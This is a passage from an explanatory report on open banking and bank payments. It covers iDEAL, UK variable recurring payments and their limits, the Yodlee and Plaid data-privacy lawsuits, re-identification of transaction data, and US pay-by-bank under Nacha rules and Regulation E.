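Comparing two neighbours under the same directive tests the explanations better than looking at Britain alone. Dutch banks launched iDEAL together in 2005. Shoppers choose their bank at the checkout, approve the payment with that bank and cannot reverse it. iDEAL has two of the supposed handicaps of payment initiation, yet Dutch shoppers use it for most of their online purchases.

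German savings and cooperative banks backed a similar service, giropay, from 2006. German banks started a second one, paydirekt, in 2015, later merged the two, and closed the combined service at the end of 2024.

Card habits don't explain the difference between Germany and the Netherlands very well, because the debit cards most people carried in both countries generally didn't work in online shops when the bank payment services began. German shoppers had other convenient choices, including direct debit, PayPal and paying an invoice after delivery. Paying by invoice also solves the refund problem, since customers see the goods before they pay. The Dutch banks promoted one brand, while German shops had to choose between rival bank services and Sofort.

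German shoppers were not against paying from a bank account, since many used Sofort even while the banks' terms forbade it.

iDEAL grew out of agreements among banks rather than PSD2's right of access. A Dutch shopper who is happy with iDEAL has little reason to try a new licensed payment initiation provider. Low use of payment initiation in a country can therefore mean either that people dislike paying from their accounts or that they already have a good way to do it.

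### Strict rules or market structure?

Payment initiation may have grown more slowly because the rules on payment access are stricter. A payment initiation company needs more capital and usually more insurance than a budgeting app, and it must send customers through a bank's check that it does not control. A company that wanted to enter the market quickly and cheaply would choose to read account data instead. The faster growth of recurring payments, which need fewer checks, is consistent with this explanation.

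The other possible explanation is that payment initiation had to displace cards, which already worked. Cards offered refunds, rewards and near-universal acceptance, and banks earned money from them. Accounting software that imports bank data faced no similar obstacle, because the alternative was typing in the data by hand.

I think the second explanation better accounts for most of the gap. Britain had applied PSD2's rules as a member state, and payment initiation overtook account information there even though companies still needed a licence and customers still had to pass a bank's check. iDEAL also succeeded with a check at every purchase. But the strict rules seem to matter for small, frequent purchases, where a saved card takes one click and an extra login is a large part of the effort.

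Strict rules may also have helped by keeping fraud low. Open Banking Limited reports a fraud rate of 0.013% of transactions between March 2024 and September 2025, compared with 0.045% for bank transfers generally. The open banking rate is lower partly because many of the payments go to the tax authority or to customers' own accounts, where fraud is rare, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the rules. But a new payment method with a reputation for fraud would have had even more trouble persuading shoppers.

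Nobody can yet say precisely how much of the lag each of the two causes explains. A bank could provide better evidence by skipping the authentication check on a random half of its customers' payments under €30, as EU law allows, and comparing how many payments are completed with and without it.

McInnes thinks the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) addresses poor interfaces and weak enforcement but leaves the commercial model unchanged, because banks still may not charge for the access the law guarantees. He expects the better opportunities to be in services beyond that legal minimum, for which outside companies may have to pay the banks.

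## Variable recurring payments in the United Kingdom: permission to pay within limits the bank enforces

A variable recurring payment removes much of the friction in payment initiation because the customer passes her bank's check only once. She gives a licensed payment initiation company a mandate to make payments from her account, in amounts and on dates that can vary within limits she has agreed to. Her bank holds a copy of those limits and compares every order with them. British banks first offered this for transfers between a customer's own accounts. In June 2026 an industry scheme extended it to payments to some companies and public bodies.

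### How the permission works

Suppose a customer wants a savings app to move spare money from her current account to her savings account at another bank. She will let the app take up to £100 at a time and £300 in a calendar month, until the end of the year. Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* describes the technical steps, and its *VRP Payments under Sweeping Access* (2026) covers what the customer sees.

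1. The customer and the company agree on the limits. The company must either let her enter them or suggest figures that she can change. The consent has to state the payee's name and account details, a maximum per payment, a maximum per period, and either an end date or that the permission is ongoing.
2. The company sends this record to her bank.
3. The company sends her to the bank, which requires strong customer authentication and shows her all the limits for approval. Face recognition could approve the consent before she has read it, so the bank should start the scan only after a delay or when she taps a button.
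4. The bank adds the savings account to her list of trusted payees, which lets it skip the check for later payments. It then issues the company an access token that lasts as long as the consent.
5. Before a payment, the company may ask whether the account holds a certain amount, and the bank answers yes or no. A company that asked often enough, with different amounts, could estimate her balance, so this payment permission includes a little read access.
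6. The company sends an order that quotes the consent. The bank checks it against the limits and either pays or refuses. The customer does not need to be online.

### Four orders of £90

In March the app sends four orders of £90.

| Order | Total for March if the bank pays | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|
| First | £90 | Pays |
| Second | £180 | Pays |
| Third | £270 | Pays |
| Fourth | £360 | Refuses |

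The fourth order is under the £100 limit per payment, but it would take the month's total over £300. Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRPS* requires the bank to return an error that names the limit the order would have breached. The app can still move £30 in March, or wait until April. Refused orders do not count towards the total. According to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, refunds do not reduce the total, so if the app sent the third £90 back, it would still have only £30 left for the month.

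The first month can have a lower limit. Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* gives the example of a £300 monthly limit that starts on 6 June. The month has 25 of its 30 days left, so the limit for June is £250. If the customer had set up her savings app on 16 June, the limit would have been £150 and the bank would have refused the second order of £90. The parties can avoid this by counting months from the day of the consent.

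Another weakness of calendar limits is that they reset on the first of the month, so the app could take £300 on 30 June and another £300 on 1 July. A single consent can hold up to six limits for different periods, from a day to a year, and the bank must enforce all of them. If the customer added a limit of £150 per calendar week, the app could take only £150 over those two days, provided they fell in the same week.

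### Compared with a direct debit and a stored card

| | Variable recurring payment | Direct debit | Stored card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The customer and the company agree on it | Normally nobody; the payee chooses each amount and tells the customer in advance | Normally nobody; the merchant chooses each amount |
| Who checks it | The customer's bank, at every order | The customer, when she reads the notice or her statement | The customer; the card company looks for fraud and checks that funds or credit are available |
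| How she cancels | With the company or at her bank | At her bank | With the merchant or the card company |

Suppose an energy supplier misreads a meter and bills a customer £950 instead of £95. If she has set up a variable recurring payment with a limit of £300 per payment, her bank blocks the payment. With a direct debit, the supplier collects the £950 unless she reacts to the notice in time. But if the supplier bills her £195 by mistake, the payment is within the limit and goes through. She would then be better off with a direct debit, because the Direct Debit Guarantee entitles her to an immediate refund from her bank when the payee makes an error.

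Limits can also block payment of a correct bill. If a customer sets her limit at £150 and her bill for a cold January is £210, the payment fails and she falls into arrears.

If a customer cancels her consent through the company, the company must tell the bank to delete it, and she would have to set up a new one to resume payments. If she cancels through the bank, the company can ask her to approve the old consent again with the same limits. Either way, a payment the company has already sent may still go through, and she still owes any money she owed before.

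The main attraction for businesses is speed. A variable recurring payment goes through Faster Payments, so the business quickly learns whether it has been paid. In The Paypers' *Modulr launches commercial VRP for its Collections Hub*, the payment company Modulr, which sells the service, says that direct debit failures have risen for five years in a row and were 9% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Its figures don't show how many of those failures came from customers who had no money.

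### From the customer's own accounts to other payees

In May 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a timetable that required OBIE, now called Open Banking Limited, to write a standard for variable recurring payments. The CMA then required the nine largest banks to allow these payments for free, but only for sweeping, which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. It wanted to help customers earn more interest on spare cash and give them alternatives to expensive overdrafts.

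In March 2022 the authority clarified what counts as sweeping. Savings accounts qualify, as do loans that compete closely with an overdraft. Mortgages, hire purchase and "buy now, pay later" accounts generally do not. A savings account that automatically passes the money on to investments doesn't qualify, although the customer may later invest the money herself.

The customer's bank often can't see who owns an account at another bank, so the payment company declares that a payment is sweeping and must be able to prove it if asked. A bank that disagrees is supposed to discuss the matter with the company and then ask Open Banking Limited to investigate and make a recommendation, rather than cut the company off. The bank therefore enforces the amount and the destination account but relies on the company's declaration for the kind of payment.

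The fixed destination is probably the customer's strongest protection. A thief who took over the savings app's servers could move £300 of her money in a month, but only into her own savings account.

The order to the nine banks does not cover payments to anyone else, which the industry calls commercial variable recurring payments. These payments need an agreement between the bank and the payment company. GoCardless (2025) says it was one of the first companies to handle such a payment, in 2022.

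The technical standard allows commercial consents to be much looser. If the bank and the company have a contract, the consent can leave out the limits or the payee, and the company supplies them with each order. The bank may even let the company carry out strong customer authentication itself. If the payee is left blank, the thief in the earlier example could send the money to his own account. If the limits are left blank too, the bank would have little to check an order against, and the customer would depend on the company's honesty and security. Banks may also add restrictions to commercial consents, which they can't do for sweeping. The sample in Modulr's *Creating a cVRP Consent* is stricter, with a named merchant, a maximum of £250 per payment and a periodic limit of £1,000.

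### The argument over what banks may charge

Price was the hardest question for commercial payments. Banks wanted to recover the cost of building the service and earn something from it. Payment companies needed a price low enough to compete with cards and direct debits, which cost large billers very little. *The commercial model for variable recurring payments*, which Frontier Economics wrote for the industry in April 2025, weighed the banks' initial and running costs, their returns, and their incentives to promote the service.

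If each bank negotiated separately with each payment company, 20 banks and 20 payment companies would need 400 contracts. The industry instead chose one agreement they could all sign, with a single access fee that the payment company pays the customer's bank for each transaction. But competitors that agree to charge the same price risk breaking competition law.

On 20 January 2026 two regulators responded with FCA and PSR's *Prioritisation Statement*. (The PSR here is the Payment Systems Regulator, not the EU regulation with the same initials.) They said that they would not, for now, prioritise an investigation of the fee under competition law. They did not decide whether the arrangement is legal. They set several conditions:

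- An independent pricing committee sets the fee, using principles agreed with the regulators.
- Banks and payment companies in the scheme may not attend its discussions, even as observers.
- The scheme may not add other charges that have the same effect as the fee.
- Members are free to join competing schemes.

The statement applies only to payments to regulated financial companies, regulated utilities, and local and central government. It lapses when new legislation takes effect or in July 2027, whichever comes first.

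The regulators argued that a new payment method needs many banks and billers at once, and that a central price would help to attract them. They also thought any harm would be small, citing the consultancy's estimate that after five years these first uses would account for about 1.2% of the recurring payments the method could eventually serve, and after ten years 3.4%. That small share is a good reason to tolerate a shared fee at first, but a weaker one if the same model spreads to shops and subscriptions, where the volumes are far larger. According to the regulators, the industry wanted a permanent fixed-fee model covering both by the end of 2026.

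### The scheme in late 2026

The UK Payments Initiative (UKPI) launched the scheme on 2 June 2026. A group of 31 banks, payment companies and other firms set up the company to run it. According to The Paypers, the first uses are payments to government, utilities, charities and financial services providers. Coverage is still incomplete, and Modulr tells its clients to offer the service only for banks that have enabled it. The list of those banks may change.

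In late 2025, the FCA put variable recurring payments at 16% of open banking transactions (Radmore, *FCA notes open banking progress*). At that share, they would have made up about six million of the 40 million open banking payments in June 2026. By July, the UK had made more than a billion open banking payments of all kinds, according to PYMNTS's *Open Banking Reaches 1 Billion Payment Milestone in the UK* (2026).

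A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) describes a consultation, closed on 6 October, in which the Treasury proposed a right of access for variable recurring payments and asked how the rules on consent and liability should adapt to payments made by AI agents. The government has also confirmed that it will take strong customer authentication out of legislation and let the FCA write the rules. The FCA says in *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative* that it wants competing schemes and, if Parliament gives it the powers, will consult on a long-term framework by the end of 2026.

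### When an unwanted payment is within the limits

The bank can check the payee's account, the amount and the date, but not whether the bill is correct, whether the supplier delivered the service, or whether the customer still wants it. If a gym keeps charging a customer £40 a month after she has left, the payments pass every check until she cancels the permission or it expires.

Customers also have reasons to set limits too high. A failed payment may cost them a late fee, and a company that suggests the limits would rather have too much room than too little. The standard requires the company to keep the limits "sufficiently narrow" for its service but doesn't give a number.

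A yearly limit helps with bills that vary. Suppose a customer's energy costs £1,440 a year, with £210 in the coldest month. A limit of £300 a month covers every bill but would allow £3,600 over the year. If she adds a yearly limit of £1,700 and the supplier tries to take £300 every month, the bank will refuse the sixth payment.

Another risk is that customers forget permissions they have given. A consent with no end date lasts indefinitely, and the bank may not withdraw the company's token just because the company has made no payments for a long time. The standard leaves it to the company to manage dormant permissions. A customer can also give several consents for the same payee, and the bank applies the limits of each one separately, so three consents of £300 a month allow £900 a month.

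The protection depends on what went wrong:

- **The bank pays an order that breaks the limits.** The customer did not consent to that payment, so the refund rules for unauthorised payments should apply. Britain kept these rules from PSD2 after it left the EU.
- **A sweep takes too much.** The money is still hers, in another account. She may have to pay overdraft interest or a late fee if her rent payment fails.
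- **A genuine company takes the wrong amount, within the limits.** She has authorised payments of that size, so it is hard to call this one unauthorised. PSD2's refund right for unexpectedly large amounts covers payments started by or through the payee, and probably doesn't help. The standard relies on an exemption from strong customer authentication for these payments, which would be unnecessary if the payee had started them. She has to complain to the company or use the scheme's dispute process.
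- **A swindler persuades her to set up the permission.** Since October 2024 British payment companies have had to reimburse most consumers tricked into sending Faster Payments, up to £85,000 per claim. This does not cover an ordinary dispute with a genuine business.

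## Harm from reading alone: the Yodlee and Plaid cases

A payment that goes wrong under a mandate appears on the customer's bank statement, but misuse of her account data usually leaves no trace she can see, which makes it hard to prove in court. Two American lawsuits filed in 2020, neither about stolen money, show the difficulty. Both were against data aggregators, which collect account data from many banks and supply it to apps. Customers accused Yodlee of selling their transaction records, and Plaid of imitating bank login pages and collecting more data than the apps needed.

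### Between the app and the bank

Suppose an American customer wants to fund a payment app from her bank account, and the app uses an aggregator to check that the account is hers.

1. She picks her bank in the app. The aggregator supplies the login screen, which looks like part of the app or of the bank.
2. She types in her username and password, and the aggregator's software uses them to open the account.
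3. The software copies data such as the account number, the balance and past transactions, and passes on what the app has ordered.
4. The app's owner pays the aggregator a fee.
5. If the aggregator keeps the password, it can come back for newer transactions without her.

Before aggregators, the app's owner would send a few cents to a customer's account and ask them to confirm the amount. Robins Kaplan's *Class Action Complaint* (2020), the opening document of the Yodlee case, notes that this usually took several days, during which customers could lose interest in the app. Aggregators sold apps a way to avoid this delay.

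The customer may also use a budgeting app and a lender that rely on the same aggregator. The aggregator can then know more about her than any of the three, although she may never have heard of it.

A customer's transactions expose her private life, and they gain commercial value once an aggregator combines them with those of millions of other customers. Yodlee's former chief product officer boasted in 2015 that the company could tell, to the day, how much 25,000 San Francisco residents had paid for water. An investor who can see daily spending at a restaurant chain can estimate its sales before the chain reports them.

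### Yodlee's data sales

Yodlee began in 1999 with software that let bank customers see all their accounts in one place. The wealth technology company Envestnet bought it in 2015 for $590 million. According to InvestmentNews' *Lawmakers demand FTC investigate Envestnet Yodlee for selling consumer financial data*, Yodlee later claimed to have more than 1,200 partner companies, including 15 of the 20 largest American banks, and to reach 25 million people.

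In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Yodlee was also selling data gathered from these people, and that some buyers paid as much as $4 million a year. Yodlee replied that a few partners received only "a small, scrubbed, de-identified, and dynamic sample of data". De-identified data has had names, account numbers and similar details removed. Yodlee admitted sharing some data but disputed how much it shared and whether the data could harm anyone.

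In January 2020 Senators Ron Wyden and Sherrod Brown and Representative Anna Eshoo asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Envestnet. They accused it of selling access to the financial data of tens of millions of Americans, according to *Wyden, Brown, Eshoo Urge FTC to Investigate Firm*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. Financial Planning's *Lawmakers call for FTC investigation of Envestnet* reports that the FTC confirmed receiving their letter. IAPP's *US lawmakers call for FTC investigation of fintech firm's data sale* reports that Yodlee rejected the accusation and said it followed regulatory standards and leading industry practice. The FTC is not known to have brought a case.

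### Wesch v. Yodlee

Deborah Wesch, who had linked her PNC Bank account to PayPal through Yodlee, sued Yodlee and Envestnet in August 2020 on behalf of everyone in her position. PayPal's screen said that Yodlee would confirm customers' bank details and check balances and transactions as needed for payments. Wesch alleged that Yodlee also kept a copy of each customer's password, continued to collect transaction data after the customer disconnected PayPal, and sold that data. She also alleged that Yodlee sent some data in unencrypted text files. Yodlee had told American securities regulators that it did not audit its own clients to make sure they kept their promises about the data.

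Yodlee argued that users had agreed to the access and had not described any tangible injury from the sale of anonymised data, according to Law360's *Clark v. Yodlee, Inc. et al*. Bloomberg Law's *Financial Software Maker Yodlee Faces Data Privacy Claims* (2021) reports that the court still let claims of invasion of privacy, deception, phishing and unjust enrichment go ahead under California law in February 2021.

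The plaintiffs later asked to represent everyone who had linked an account to PayPal through Yodlee between January 2014 and August 2020, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs bringing US privacy claims against Yodlee seek class certification* (2024). The judge refused in September 2024 because, according to Song's *California federal court denies class certification in data privacy case* (2024), there was no evidence that Yodlee had collected transaction data from any of the people who wanted to represent the class. Song's law firm, Covington, defended Yodlee, but the independent news service MLex describes the next ruling in much the same way.

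That ruling came in January 2025, when five plaintiffs remained and the case had become Clark v. Yodlee. Two dropped out because they had used the service only after they sued. For the other three, the judge rejected the unjust enrichment claim for lack of evidence that Yodlee had taken their transactions or profited wrongly from their data. She rejected the phishing claim because they could not show that any violation had harmed them. Inside Class Actions' *California federal court grants summary judgment on most claims* (2025), also from Covington, and Dinzeo's *US judge narrows PayPal users' privacy lawsuit against Yodlee over data harvesting* (2025) both report that the claim left for a jury was that Yodlee had invaded the plaintiffs' privacy by storing their bank logins.

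In March 2025 the judge was still deciding which documents to keep secret (Kim, 2025, *Order on Additional Motions to Seal*). As of May 2026, Law360's list of events in the case included no trial or settlement.

The plaintiffs lost most of their case because they could not show that Yodlee had collected their records. This is hard for a customer to prove, because the aggregator holds the evidence and a buyer who receives her purchases under a code number has no reason to contact her. The court never held that selling de-identified transactions was lawful.

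### Plaid's login pages and the $58 million settlement

Plaid connects bank accounts to apps such as the payment service Venmo and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Eleven people sued it in 2020. They alleged that Plaid made its login screens look like those of customers' own banks, without making clear that customers were typing their passwords into Plaid's software. They also alleged that Plaid used the passwords to collect far more data than the apps needed, and sold that data. The data allegedly included locations, contacts and details of joint accounts, according to the legal research site Midpage.

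In April 2021 the court dismissed the federal privacy claims, including one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The law firm Proskauer notes that this claim failed on procedural grounds, so the court did not decide whether logging in with a customer's password counts as hacking. Five state-law claims survived, including invasion of privacy and breach of California's Anti-Phishing Act. Plaid agreed to pay $58 million to settle the case before any of them reached trial. The judge gave final approval in July 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Plaid to Pay $58 Million to Settle Data Privacy Class Action* (2022).

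Plaid's $58 million settlement covered about 98 million people, or roughly 59 cents each. Daily Journal's *$58M deal settles class privacy claims against fintech firm Plaid* (2022) reports that lawyers' fees took $11 million. Notifying people was expected to cost up to about $4 million more, leaving some $43 million. Only people who filed a claim got a share. If one person in fifty had filed, each claimant would have received about $22.

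The changes to Plaid's conduct matter more to most customers than the money. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Approval of a Class Action Settlement* (2021) lists them:

- **Deletion.** Plaid had to delete transaction data on users who had never connected an app that asked for it. It also had to delete the data of users whose login it knew no longer worked, for example because they had changed the password.
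- **Login screens.** The consent screen had to name Plaid, explain its role and require a clear act of agreement. The password screen had to state that the user was giving her details to Plaid, and could not use her bank's colour scheme.
- **Collection.** Plaid could store only the kinds of data that the user's app had requested or that Plaid needed for its services, unless she expressly agreed to more.
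- **Control.** Plaid had to advertise Plaid Portal, a website where users can see their connections and delete data.
- **Privacy policy.** Plaid had to explain what it collected, why, with whom it shared the data and when it deleted it.

Nothing in this list forbids selling data. Under the rule on collection, Plaid also decides what data its own services need. Each commitment lasted three years, and Plaid had 180 days to make any changes it hadn't already made. If nobody appealed, the last commitments expired in early 2026, a few months before ChatGPT users began linking accounts through Plaid. Plaid may well have kept the practices, but the settlement no longer requires it to.

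Two Proskauer lawyers said in Vixio's *US Judge Approves Plaid Privacy Suit Settlement* that some companies might treat the terms as a benchmark, although they are not law. Without regulation, then, a private settlement became the closest thing American aggregators had to a standard.

### What the passwords could have done

Screen scraping gave both aggregators passwords that could also have been used to attempt payments. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised this risk in his April 2016 letter to shareholders, which Robins Kaplan quotes. He warned that if a rogue employee at an aggregator used a customer's passcode to steal from her, she would bear the loss. As a banker he had an interest in discouraging aggregators, and his view of liability favoured the banks.

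Nobody alleged that Yodlee or Plaid had moved customers' money. The complaints were about data, so it was no defence that the companies had left payments alone. But the one claim against Yodlee that survived concerned the stored logins, the part of its practice closest to payment access.

The Plaid settlement excludes accounts that customers connected only by logging in on the bank's own site, because Plaid never saw those passwords. Robins Kaplan alleged that Yodlee already used this method in Europe to comply with PSD2 while still collecting passwords in the United States.

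### Can a buyer put names to the records?

Yodlee's defence depended heavily on de-identification. The best-known evidence against relying on it is *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli, Singh and colleagues, *Science*, 2015). The researchers used three months of card purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in one unnamed country, without names or account numbers. They picked a few of a person's purchases at random, each described by shop and day, and checked whether anyone else in the data had made all the same purchases. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the rough price as well raised the chance of singling someone out by 22% on average.

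A simple calculation shows why so few purchases are needed to identify someone. Suppose one cardholder in a thousand used a particular bakery on a particular Tuesday. About 1,100 of the 1.1 million people match that purchase. If one in a thousand of those also bought petrol at a certain station on Thursday, about one person is left. More purchases are needed in practice, because neighbours use the same shops and their purchases overlap more than this.

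Blurring the data gave only limited protection. With shops merged into large groups and dates into periods of about two weeks, four purchases identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten identified more than 80%.

The researchers measured how many people were unique in the data but did not identify anyone by name. To do that, an attacker would need to know several of a person's purchases already, as a colleague, a former partner or a shop with a loyalty scheme might. The attacker would also need to know that the person was in the data. If the sample included only one customer in ten, a match might be someone else with similar purchases, and the person sought might not be in the sample at all. Yodlee's reference to a small sample is therefore a partial defence.

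Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2016) objected in *Science* that the original data had not been properly anonymised. They applied established anonymisation methods to an artificial set of transactions, grouping records so that each person looked the same as several others. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016) replied that the artificial data was nothing like real purchase histories, and that such methods fail on real ones.

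A company can make transaction data safe if it removes enough detail, but the detail is much of what buyers pay for. The news site Vice described a leaked Yodlee document that listed a customer code, the amount, the date and the shop's city and postcode for each purchase. The 2015 study used the same kinds of detail, but with more exact locations and less exact prices. The risk also depends heavily on how long a customer keeps the same code. If the code changed every month, someone who recognised four of a customer's purchases in March would learn only her other purchases that month.

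Many buyers would not need individual records. The investor who wants a restaurant chain's daily sales could buy a daily total, which would reveal very little about any one diner as long as it covered many people. Selling individual purchase records for that purpose creates unnecessary risk.

### Credit and marketing

Some uses of transaction data require the customer's identity. A lender who reads an applicant's account can see that she pays her rent on time, which helps people with no credit history, but he can also see where she shops. In 2008 the FTC accused CompuCredit, an American card company, of cutting customers' credit limits under undisclosed rules that penalised payments to marriage counsellors, tyre repair shops and pawnshops. CompuCredit used its own card data, but a lender could apply the same rules to an aggregator's records of accounts at any bank.

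Marketing profiles are harder for a customer to detect than a refused loan. A company that sees overdraft fees and payday loan repayments can identify people who are short of money and offer expensive credit to them, who see only an advertisement.

European data protection law restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect people. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling helps people who are refused credit more than people who receive advertisements.

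### People who never signed up

A customer's transaction records also contain data about other people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, calls these people "silent parties" in *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive and the GDPR* (2020).

Suppose a piano teacher has twenty pupils who pay her by bank transfer, and six of them use budgeting apps connected to one aggregator. The aggregator holds her name, perhaps her account number, and a record of six monthly payments of €120 each. It could estimate her income and notice when a pupil leaves. She never consented to this, so she cannot stop it by withdrawing consent, and she has no contract with the aggregator or any of the apps.

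The EDPB accepts that an app may process such data to serve its own customer, because it has a legitimate interest in doing so and the customer could hardly see her payments otherwise. The app may not use the data for another purpose unless the law provides for it. The board reasons that the app also cannot ask the teacher's permission, because it would first have to process her data to contact her, and it has no legal basis for that. The board therefore expects companies to apply technical safeguards such as encryption.

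The Plaid settlement would have paid the teacher nothing, because it covered only people who owned a connected account. A joint account holder might have qualified even if the other holder had made the connection.

### What the aggregators can say for themselves

Some of the aggregators' arguments are good. Customers chose to connect their accounts, and many wanted the result. Checking that an account exists, belongs to the customer and holds enough money prevents failed payments and some fraud. Fraud detection can also require more than one customer's data, since unusual patterns stand out only when compared with ordinary ones.

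Consent covers less than the aggregators claimed, however. A customer who lets Yodlee check her balance so that a PayPal payment goes through has not obviously agreed to let it sell records of her grocery purchases to an investment firm. Fraud prevention justifies keeping some records, but not selling them to investors. De-identifying the records reduces the harm from a sale, but it does not show that she permitted the sale.

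### Would PSD2 have stopped these practices?

PSD2 limits the use of account data to the service the customer asked for. This rule forbids most of the conduct alleged in the two cases, but the bank could block only part of it.

| Alleged practice | Under PSD2 | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Login screen that resembles the bank's | Not clearly forbidden, though the company must identify itself to the bank | Mainly data protection authorities |
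| Keeping the password for other uses | Forbidden | The supervisor, if it finds out |
| Collecting data after the customer disconnects | Forbidden | The bank, once it knows that she has withdrawn access |
| Taking transactions when the app needed only to verify the account | Forbidden | The bank, where its interface limits each consent to certain data |
| Selling transaction records | Forbidden without separate consent | The supervisor, if it finds out |
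| Using records to detect payment fraud | Allowed where necessary | Not applicable |

The exception for separate consent comes from the EDPB's guidelines, which let an information company use the data for another purpose if the customer agrees to it under data protection law. The consent must be free and specific, so the company could not hide it in a privacy policy or make the budgeting service depend on it. But a company could offer her three months free in return for permission to sell her data, and the authorities might have to decide case by case whether she consented freely.

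It is less clear how the directive's limit applies to de-identified data. The limit covers "any data", and stripping names from a customer's records to sell them is itself a use she did not ask for. A company could answer that truly anonymous statistics are no longer her data. The first reading seems to fit the plain wording better, although it would also cover harmless totals.

The limit also applies only to the licensed company. If a customer asks that company to send her transactions to a mortgage broker, the broker needs no PSD2 licence to keep them, and only general data protection law governs what he does with them.

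PSD2's main advantage over the American lawsuits is that a European supervisor can demand a company's records and act on a forbidden sale without showing that any particular customer was harmed. Yodlee's customers had to show that their own data had been taken and that this had harmed them, and after more than four years of litigation they had shown neither for the transaction data.

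## Pay-by-bank in the United States, where no licence covers payment initiation

An American shop can take payment straight from a customer's bank account without a payment initiation licence, because the United States has none. In the usual method, which the industry calls pay-by-bank, an aggregator obtains the customer's account number and the shop's bank then collects the money. This is a pull payment, whereas payment initiation companies under PSD2 send push payments.

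### One purchase, from login to debit

Suppose a shopper in Ohio buys a $120 coat online and chooses to pay from her bank account. Plaid's *Introduction to Auth* describes the process until the shop or its payment processor has her account and routing numbers.

1. The checkout opens Plaid's window, where she picks her bank. She logs in, at many large banks on the bank's own page, and selects her checking account.
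2. The shop receives an access token. With it the shop can fetch the account number and the routing number, which identifies her bank. Alternatively, it gives its processor a separate token, and the processor fetches the numbers without the shop seeing them.
3. The shop or the processor can also check the balance, the owner's name and the risk that the payment will fail.
4. The processor passes an order for $120 to the shop's bank, which sends it through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries American direct debits and salaries in batches.
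5. Her bank takes $120 from the account. If the account is closed or empty, it sends the order back, usually within two business days.

A returning shopper can skip the login if she has already connected her account. *Verification with Plaid*, a merchant guide from the payment company Adyen, tells the shop to check for this first.

The customer's bank never asks her whether she wants to pay the $120. When she logs in, it asks her about sharing data. When the debit arrives, it has only an assurance from the shop's bank that she agreed to the payment, on a page her own bank never saw.

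### An account number is enough

The shop obtained only data from her bank. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026) describes data access as typically read-only, and says companies can then use the data to initiate payments. A connection that cannot send orders to her bank can therefore still supply all the data a debit needs. The company must find a bank willing to submit the debit and is legally required to have her authorisation, but her bank doesn't check the authorisation before it pays.

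Account numbers worked this way long before aggregators existed. American cheques have the routing and account numbers printed on them, so anyone she has ever paid by cheque could have copied them. An employer uses the same numbers to pay her salary in, and a gym uses them to take its fee out.

In the United States, the important distinction therefore falls within read access. A budgeting app that receives the shopper's balances and transactions can debit her if it also receives her account number, but not otherwise. Plaid treats account numbers as a separate product, so an app that did not get consent for them when she first linked her account has to send her through the connection screens again. This is a useful control, but it depends on Plaid and on her noticing that sharing the number allows debits.

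Europe has a similar gap. An account information company may learn the customer's account number, and a European direct debit also starts with that number and a mandate held by the payee. PSD2 stops the account information company from sending a payment order through the bank's interface, but it does not stop a company with a direct debit contract from using the number to collect a debit.

### The rules that do the work of a licence

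The shop's bank does most of the vetting that a European supervisor would do. Only a bank can submit debits to the network, either for its own clients or for processors that act for them, and it guarantees to the other banks that each debit is authorised. If a debit was not authorised, the bank has to take it back. It therefore has good reason to examine a shop's business, limit how much the shop may collect and hold back some of the takings as a reserve. Its contract with the shop sets these terms, so they can be stricter at some banks than at others.

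Nacha, an association, writes the network's rules. Banks agree to follow them and pass the duties on to their clients by contract. A shop must obtain the customer's authorisation in clear terms, keep a record of it for two years after the authorisation ends, and produce the record on request. For debits that customers authorise online, the shop must also run a "commercially reasonable" system for detecting fraud. Since 19 March 2021, this system has had to validate accounts. Nacha's *Supplementing Fraud Detection Standards for WEB Debits* requires validation the first time an account number is used and whenever the number changes.

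Nacha does not require a particular validation method. Nacha's *Account Validation Rule Live March 19* lists a test entry sent ahead of the first payment, tiny payments whose amounts the customer confirms, and commercial services, among others. According to Nacha's *Account Validation FAQs* (2020), each company must decide with its own advisers what is reasonable for its business. Validation shows that the account is open and can take debits, but it need not show that the account belongs to the person at the checkout. A thief with someone else's cheque could pass a test entry but would fail at a bank login, so the aggregator's method gives the shop more assurance than the rule requires.

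Nacha also monitors return rates. If customers' banks return more than 0.5% of a company's debits as unauthorised over 60 days, Nacha can question the company's bank, require it to bring the rate down and impose fines. A shop that submits 20,000 debits in 60 days can have up to 100 such returns without exceeding the threshold. The thresholds are higher for returns caused by bad account details (3%) and for returns for any reason (15%).

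This works well against a careless business that wants to stay in the network, but much less well against a swindler who plans to leave. He could open a business account, submit 1,000 debits of $80 and withdraw the $80,000 the next day. By the time the returns arrive, the rate no longer matters to him. The protection against him is the limit his bank set at the start.

State law requires a licence only where a company handles the money. Nearly every state requires a money transmitter licence from businesses that receive money to pass on, but many exempt a processor that collects as the shop's appointed agent, because paying the agent settles the shopper's debt. Plaid does not act as the payment processor when it supplies account numbers, so these laws usually don't cover it. PSD2, by contrast, requires a licence from a company that initiates payments even if it never handles the money.

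### The path of an $800 loss

Federal law protects the shopper through Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Suppose a thief copies her account and routing numbers from a shop with poor data security. On 3 March a company he controls debits her account for $800. Her bank sends her March statement on the 31st.

1. She reports the debit to her own bank. She does not need to know which company leaked the numbers.
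2. The bank must investigate. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises laws, gives the deadline as ten business days, or 45 days if the bank credits her provisionally in the meantime.
3. Once she has signed a statement that she did not authorise the debit, the bank sends it back through the network, and the thief's bank has to return the $800.
4. The thief's bank tries to recover the money from his company under their contract. If the company's account is empty, that bank bears the loss.

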